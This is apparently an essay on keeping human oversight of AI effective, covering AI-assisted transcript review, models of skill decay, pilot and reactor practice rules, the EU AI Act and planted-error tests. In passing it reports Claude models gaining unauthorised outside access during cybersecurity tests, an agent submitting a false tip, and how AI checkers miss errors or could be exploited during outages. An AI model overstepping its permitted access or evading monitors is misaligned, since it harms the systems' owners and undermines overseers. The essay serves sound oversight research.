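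Much of what people ask AI to do has no exact specification. Mitchell and colleagues note that long pieces of text or code often have no single correct answer to check against. No formal proof can establish that a letter to a grieving family is tactful, or that a company should close one of its factories. A proof checker also could not have established whether anyone saw a man in a Philadelphia street, because that depends on what happened there, not on what follows from definitions.

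Even an open-ended task can have limits that software can check exactly. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it to fill in and send a form. Software can detect that a program is about to submit a form without judging whether the form is "destructive", so it could have stopped the false tip.

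The omission resembles the one in the sorting example, where the specification left out something its author would certainly have wanted. A rule against submitting any form would also stop an agent from booking an appointment or ordering spare parts. Anthropic could have accepted that restriction in a test, where nobody needed the results of the form, but a business that uses agents for its bookings could not.

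The cleaning procedure in the mills was a safeguard of this kind, since the minder only had to check where his two piecers were standing.

### AI that checks AI

One AI system can still help people check another where no proof is possible, most obviously by reading far more than they can.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of what the models had done and found three incidents. To save time, it had used an AI agent to search for the transcripts it needed, and the agent missed some. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with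 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed all of these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

People could not have done that review themselves in any reasonable time. At one minute per transcript, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read all 9.2 million. So AI made possible a kind of oversight that no amount of human skill alone could have provided.

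Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a checker that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to find. Preparation for an outside review exposed the gap in the first search, so Anthropic had good reason not to rely on AI searches alone.

Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, which may miss similar errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 10 percent get past both, and the second checker makes people more confident without catching any more errors. A company can reduce this risk by using a checker from a different developer, or one that looks at different evidence, such as the network's record of which outside computers a model contacted.

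This sort of checking works best when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a transcript shows a model entering someone else's system. A person can then check a sample to see whether the checker was right. Anthropic's automated check on permission requests is similar, and it stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

Open-ended work is harder to check, and a second AI model makes checking easier only for someone who already has some skill. If one model writes a legal strategy and another criticises it, the criticism may help a good lawyer see a weakness, but a client who can't tell a good objection from a bad one will find both documents persuasive.

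Gaube and colleagues describe how an organisation can divide oversight among several people. An operator watches individual outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases, and developers look for trends in the system's behaviour over days or weeks. A hospital could, for example, let generalists use a diagnostic system and send doubtful cases to specialists. The generalists would still need to recognise which cases were doubtful, unless the system could do so reliably.

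### What the checkers leave to people

The mule had an automatic checker too. The governing motion, including the version Metcalf and Gibbons patented in 1873, took over a correction Roberts's original mechanism had left to the minder. It could do so because the height of a wire resting against the threads gave an exact measure of their tightness. The minder's job shrank to the faults the wire didn't measure, such as broken threads and soft noses.

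Tests, proof checkers and transcript scans similarly handle the questions that someone has managed to state exactly and leave the rest to people. Bainbridge had noticed this division in industrial plants, where operators did the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate. The remaining work is therefore not necessarily easy. Gan and Gan argue that a good checker can also weaken an organisation's reasons for maintaining human skill.

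Programming gives some idea of how much human work can remain. Code is easier to check than most of what AI produces, because a company can run it, test it and sometimes prove things about it. Even so, according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code.

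The 88 percent figure combines two kinds of help. An engineer who tells an agent which feature to build next is steering it, and may need to know more about the product than about code. Noticing that a change would corrupt a database takes the skill that programmers had before agents arrived. If most of the human contributions were steering, the company could lose a good deal of coding skill without weakening its oversight much. The figure also comes from a single company at a time when its models were improving quickly. But if code still needs this much human help even though there are many ways to test it, medicine and law are unlikely to need less.

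## How much skill to keep in reserve, and how rules require it

If people have to catch some of an AI system's errors, their employer has to decide how much to spend on keeping them able to do it. Automatic checks help them most of the time. The harder question is how well they would do when those checks fail, because experts can't be trained quickly.

In September 2026 Gan and Gan published a mathematical model of the decision about how much skill to keep in reserve. In the model, the staff of an organisation, such as a software company, look for a certain kind of error with help from an automatic checker. Their reserve of skill is how well they could still detect such errors without the checker.

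### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Suppose each change to a program leaves a reviewer more or less suspicious, and we give her suspicion a score. Scores for correct changes scatter around zero, and scores for faulty ones scatter around some higher number. She flags every change that scores above a fixed threshold. The more evidence she has, the further apart the two groups lie and the fewer errors she misses. In the units of Gan and Gan's numerical example, the probability m of missing an error is

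m = Φ(a − √(B + K + G)).

K is the reviewers' trained skill at this task. G is the checker's precision, meaning how much evidence it adds, and is zero when the checker fails. B is the evidence people would notice without special training. The threshold a depends on how many false alarms the company accepts, and is 1.645 if reviewers may wrongly flag 5 percent of correct changes. Φ is the standard function that turns a position on a bell curve into a probability. With B at 0.25 and neither skill nor a checker, m is 0.874, so untrained people would miss about seven errors in eight.

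Skill and the checker both add evidence under the square root, and each further piece of evidence usually helps less than the one before. The value of skill therefore depends on how good the checker is. Without a checker, raising K from 2 to 3 increases detection by 12 percentage points. The three checkers in the example have precisions of 2.25, 6.25 and 16. With them, the same improvement in skill adds 7.5 points, 2.7 points and about a tenth of a point. In symbols,

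∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0,

which means that extra skill prevents fewer misses as the checker gets more precise.

In the model, this always holds if reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag more than 2.28 percent of correct work. Under a stricter limit, the threshold for flagging can be so high that most faulty changes score below it. A little more evidence then moves them closer to the threshold but pushes few over it, and the next piece of evidence catches more errors than the last. Skill and the checker can then make each other more valuable, but only while together they detect fewer than half of the errors, so this can't happen if the checker already finds half without trained help.

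The result also depends on people and the checker supplying separate evidence that can be added together. Some tools instead make an expert's judgement more valuable. For example, a scan might reveal a shadow that only a radiologist can interpret.

Gan and Gan then let the company choose in each period, given the checker it has, how much routine checking to leave to people as practice and how much separate training to buy. The company loses 15 percent of its skill per period. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, usually for several periods in a row. The table shows the company's position after the checker has worked for a long time, and what happens when the checker then fails.

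| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Skill (K) | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the company detects nearly every error until the checker fails, and then it detects only about one in five. It starts retraining at once and has almost caught up after ten periods, so most of the extra danger comes early in the outage.

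This company foresees the loss of skill and pays for all the harm that missed errors cause. Over the long run it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for a company with the weakest checker. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other company. A manager who looks at the average will be satisfied despite the greater risk to customers during outages.

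The company could also set itself a minimum, such as always keeping enough skill to detect half of the errors without the checker. With the best checker, this raises its total cost, including the harm from missed errors, by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units. In this example, that is still lower than the 1.203 for a company with the intermediate checker.

A company that bears only part of the harm has less reason to keep skill in reserve. With the intermediate checker, a company that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. When the checker first fails, the company that bears 30 percent detects 23 percent of errors, compared with 50 percent for the company that bears all the harm.

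### Skill that lasts until help arrives

A plan to retrain people after the checker fails does nothing for the decisions they have to make in the meantime. Suppose reviewers need a skill of 1 to meet the company's standard and lose 10 percent of their skill each period. Training that begins when the checker fails first takes effect four periods later, so they must get through the current period and the next three with the skill they already have. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left at the end, they need to start with

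1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372.

The reserve therefore has to be 37 percent larger than the standard, unless people already in training will be ready during the outage or checking by hand keeps staff in practice.

The 10 percent is an assumption, like the 15 percent in the larger example and all the model's other numbers. Nobody has measured how quickly code reviewers lose the ability to find errors unaided, and the starting skill they need depends heavily on this rate. If they lose 1 percent per period, it need only be 1.03, which hardly requires a plan, but if they lose 15 percent, it has to be 1.63. The studies of pilots and endoscopists can't supply the rate, because most of those on pilots compared different pilots at one time and the colonoscopy results conflict.

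Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a similar decision but distinguish improvements in an AI's capability (how well it works when it functions) from improvements in its reliability (how rarely it fails). In their model, a worker who is less productive than the AI is useful to the firm as a substitute when the AI fails. Greater capability alone does not make that substitute less valuable, whereas in Gan and Gan's model a more informative checker does reduce the value of skill.

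Improving a machine makes human skill less valuable when people catch errors while the machine is working. A reviewer who reads each change alongside a checker catches errors this way, so a better checker makes her less necessary. But a driverless car calls a remote specialist only when it meets a situation it cannot handle, so better driving on ordinary roads does not change the value of the specialist's skill.

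In Singh and colleagues' model, a system that rarely fails seldom needs a substitute. But workers learn best from a system that mostly works and sometimes fails, so a firm may involve them most when reliability is moderate. The self-acting mule, whose governing motion slipped, was moderately reliable.

Singh and colleagues also ask which workers would get the practice. A firm whose workers can't leave would involve its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can change jobs and firms all pay about the same, a firm may instead give more practice to its stronger workers, because the chance to build skill helps attract them. That would be bad for the supply of overseers, because beginners need the practice most. Like Gan and Gan, Singh and colleagues derive their results from assumptions rather than estimating them from firms' behaviour.

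### Practice rules for reactors and airliners

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long required operators to practise to maintain their skills. In the American regulations, eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* requires a licensed operator at a nuclear power plant to actively do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, roughly a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

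Hours alone would be a weak guarantee of skill, because an operator could work all seven shifts in a quarter without anything going wrong. As Gan and Gan point out, the regulations also require operators to take an operating test every year and to practise handling specified abnormal events annually, on a simulator where necessary.

The basic rule for airline pilots is simpler. The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires at least three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or a good enough simulator. A pilot who has not done this must make three more under a check pilot, who is authorised to assess other pilots. These must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing from an instrument approach at the lowest permitted limits. The check pilot can then require further manoeuvres.

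This rule ensures that pilots have recently taken off and landed, but it does not specify how much of the flying they must do by hand. In January 2013, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, issued advice on manual flying. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low, but did not require it.

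Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) concluded that the FAA had no way of knowing whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of nine randomly selected airlines, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in one.

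The required tests did not fill the gap. A pilot who evaluated candidates for the FAA told the auditors that most of them switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid mistakes while being graded. Airlines also could not safely rely on pilots' own reports. In Gillen's study of basic flying, 80 percent of the pilots said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet the group's average scores were below the licensing standard.

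The FAA replied that a new training rule already required more manual manoeuvres. The auditors answered that the agency had not explained how it knew these would be enough. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) lists the additions, which include recovery from a stall and manually flown arrivals. It also advises airlines against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. In Europe, some airlines required full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible at lower altitudes, according to the aviation regulator EASA.

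The FAA's objection to quotas is reasonable. Pilots who have flown recently tend to fly better by hand, but an airline can't work out from that correlation whether its pilots need two hours of hand flying a month or twenty. To find out, someone would have to record how much each pilot flies by hand and compare it with later test results. An airline can keep such records without imposing a quota, but few of the airlines the auditors visited were keeping them.

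Gan and Gan propose adapting the reactor rules for people who check AI systems. Each reviewer would do a minimum amount of checking without the aid, take a regular test without it, and return under supervision after falling below the minimum. They would set the minimum by how many errors the organisation needs its reviewers to detect, not by hours.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers should be able to monitor a system for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output and override it. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use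 these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Neither article applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing the Act were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

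The amendment also weakened a related duty in Article 4. Companies had been obliged to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they need only take measures to help them develop that understanding. The sentence in Article 26 about overseers' competence did not change, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

That sentence does not tell an employer how to maintain competence once AI does the routine work. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also does not specify how anyone should verify what overseers could do while an automated component was unavailable. A bank might appoint a loan officer with twenty years' experience in 2027 and leave every ordinary application to an AI system until 2032. One could argue that the bank would break the law if she had lost her skill by then, because Article 26 requires overseers to *have* the necessary competence,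 not just to have had it when they started. But without a test, neither the bank nor the regulator would know whether she had lost it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that regulators should instead set measurable standards for people and AI working together, such as detection rates, and require staff to maintain their competence as pilots do. Such a rule might require loan officers working without AI to find at least 80 percent of the errors in a set of test applications while wrongly flagging no more than 5 percent of the sound ones. This would be harder to satisfy with a chart, but also more expensive to write and enforce, since each kind of work would need its own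 test, kept up to date.

### Unaided practice

The most direct remedy for skill decay is to give people back some of the work that AI displaced. For this reason, Tsim and colleagues consider decay the simplest skill problem in medical training to treat. They also think it is the easiest to notice, because a doctor does worse on assessments she used to pass. But the decline will show only if someone keeps assessing her without AI.

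*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between work with and without AI. It adds that practice has to include feedback and a conscious effort to improve, so just turning the tool off on Fridays might achieve little. These recommendations are not the results of trials, and the best evidence that practice helps still comes from the studies of pilots and of medical simulation.

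When people do some of the work without AI to maintain their skill, they do that work worse or more slowly than they would with it. If a hospital whose results matched those of the Swedish mammography trial read a tenth of its mammograms without AI to keep its radiologists in practice, it would detect about 79.8 percent of cancers instead of 80.5, missing about seven more in every 1,000.

It could avoid those seven by having radiologists practise on old mammograms with known diagnoses. This would take staff time but add no risk to patients, and the radiologists would get immediate feedback. Old cases may not include whatever unfamiliar tumour causes the AI to fail, but a random tenth of ordinary work usually wouldn't either.

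For beginners, the same idea means working without AI before they get access to it. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that require a minimum number of unaided cases first.

### Planted errors

An organisation can find out what people are able to detect by hiding known errors in work that someone has already verified. Software engineers have checked their own tests this way since the 1970s. Anthropic did something similar when it showed testers a dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt.

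Gan and Gan suggest testing people with the checker, people without it, and the checker alone. In their model the scores should add, so if people score 2.71 alone and the checker scores 6.25 alone, they should score 8.96 together. If they score only 7, some of the checker's evidence is wasted, either because it duplicates what people already notice or because they defer to the checker instead of combining its evidence with their own. Repeating the checker's test on recent work can also reveal that the checker has begun to fail unnoticed.

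Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it. When Dissanayake and colleagues told participants which defects they had missed, the participants fixed a much larger share of the next ones. Suppose a developer answers 100 permission prompts a day and meets a dangerous one every ten days. Adding one harmless imitation a day would make dangerous-looking prompts eleven times as common, while giving the developer only about 1 percent more prompts to answer. It is unknown whether this would keep people alert for years, and they might come to treat every alarming prompt as a test.

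Accurate measurement requires many cases. Gan and Gan calculate the precision of a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 correct ones. If a reviewer appears to detect half of the errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 31 to 69 percent. At five minutes a case, the test would take her nearly 17 hours. A company would therefore do better to pool the results of a whole team or spread the planted cases over months of ordinary work. It would also need a dependable way to remove every planted error afterwards, because any left in would be real faults.

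A good score applies only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. It would not have shown whether a scientist could notice an AI agent running commands on a university's server.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own, which Mitchell and colleagues call anchoring. A hospital can counter this by requiring doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. According to the title of a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, which Gan and Gan cite, "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. These are design features that make people think before they accept an answer.

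Each judgement recorded under this remedy is also a small test of a doctor's unaided skill on a real case, an advantage that the remedy's supporters could make more of. If the hospital later learns the right diagnoses, it can track each doctor's unaided accuracy from year to year without a separate exam, while patients still get the benefit of the AI.

The main drawback is the time it takes, since the doctor has to do the whole job before the AI can help. She may also hold on to her own answer too firmly. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. This risk is greatest when the AI is much more accurate than its overseer, as it was on the hardest diagnostic cases in Microsoft's study.

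A reviewer can't write 2,000 lines of code herself before reading an agent's version, but she can write down what the code should do. If she notes in advance that refunds should reduce a customer's total, she can test the agent's code against that. Writing this down takes a minute or two and practises the part of her skill that the agent's finished code might otherwise replace.

### Rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention. This could mean changing places every half hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch an uneventful display, or alternating weeks of overseeing the AI with weeks of doing the work by hand, which would maintain skill instead. If a company used only the half-hour rotation, its reviewers might stay alert but slowly forget how to code.

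Neither kind is supported by direct evidence from AI work. Short turns make sense given what psychologists know about vigilance, and they waste little time if each item stands alone, as a mammogram does. They suit a long-running agent less well. If a reviewer needs fifteen minutes to understand what the agent has been doing, she would spend half of every thirty-minute turn catching up.

Longer rotation requires more staff. A company that needs eight reviewers at any time, and wants each to spend one week in nine writing code by hand, has to employ nine. The ninth still produces useful code, though more slowly than an agent would. The company gets reviewers who have recently done the work they are judging, and someone who can step in when a reviewer is ill.

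Reviewers may welcome the change. Faas and colleagues note that oversight can become monotonous and remote from the work an expert trained for, which gives the best reviewers a reason to leave.

### When a reserve is too expensive

Some standards require more skill in reserve than a company can afford to keep. Gan and Gan's company with the intermediate checker would need 6.3 times the skill it has to detect 99 percent of errors without the checker. It might want a standard this high if it feared sabotage, because an attacker who knew the checker would be down could wait until then to act.

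The company can reduce the skill it needs by accepting more false alarms during an outage. If reviewers at the company with the best checker are allowed to flag 20 percent of correct changes instead of 5 percent, they detect 50.6 percent of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5 percent. This will delay a lot of good work, but only until the checker is running again. The company could also arrange in advance for a second checker.

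An organization needs no skill in reserve if it can safely stop work, as a minder could stop his mule. A software company can hold back most changes until its checker returns, but a hospital can't postpone an emergency diagnosis, so it has a much stronger reason to pay for skill it hopes not to use.
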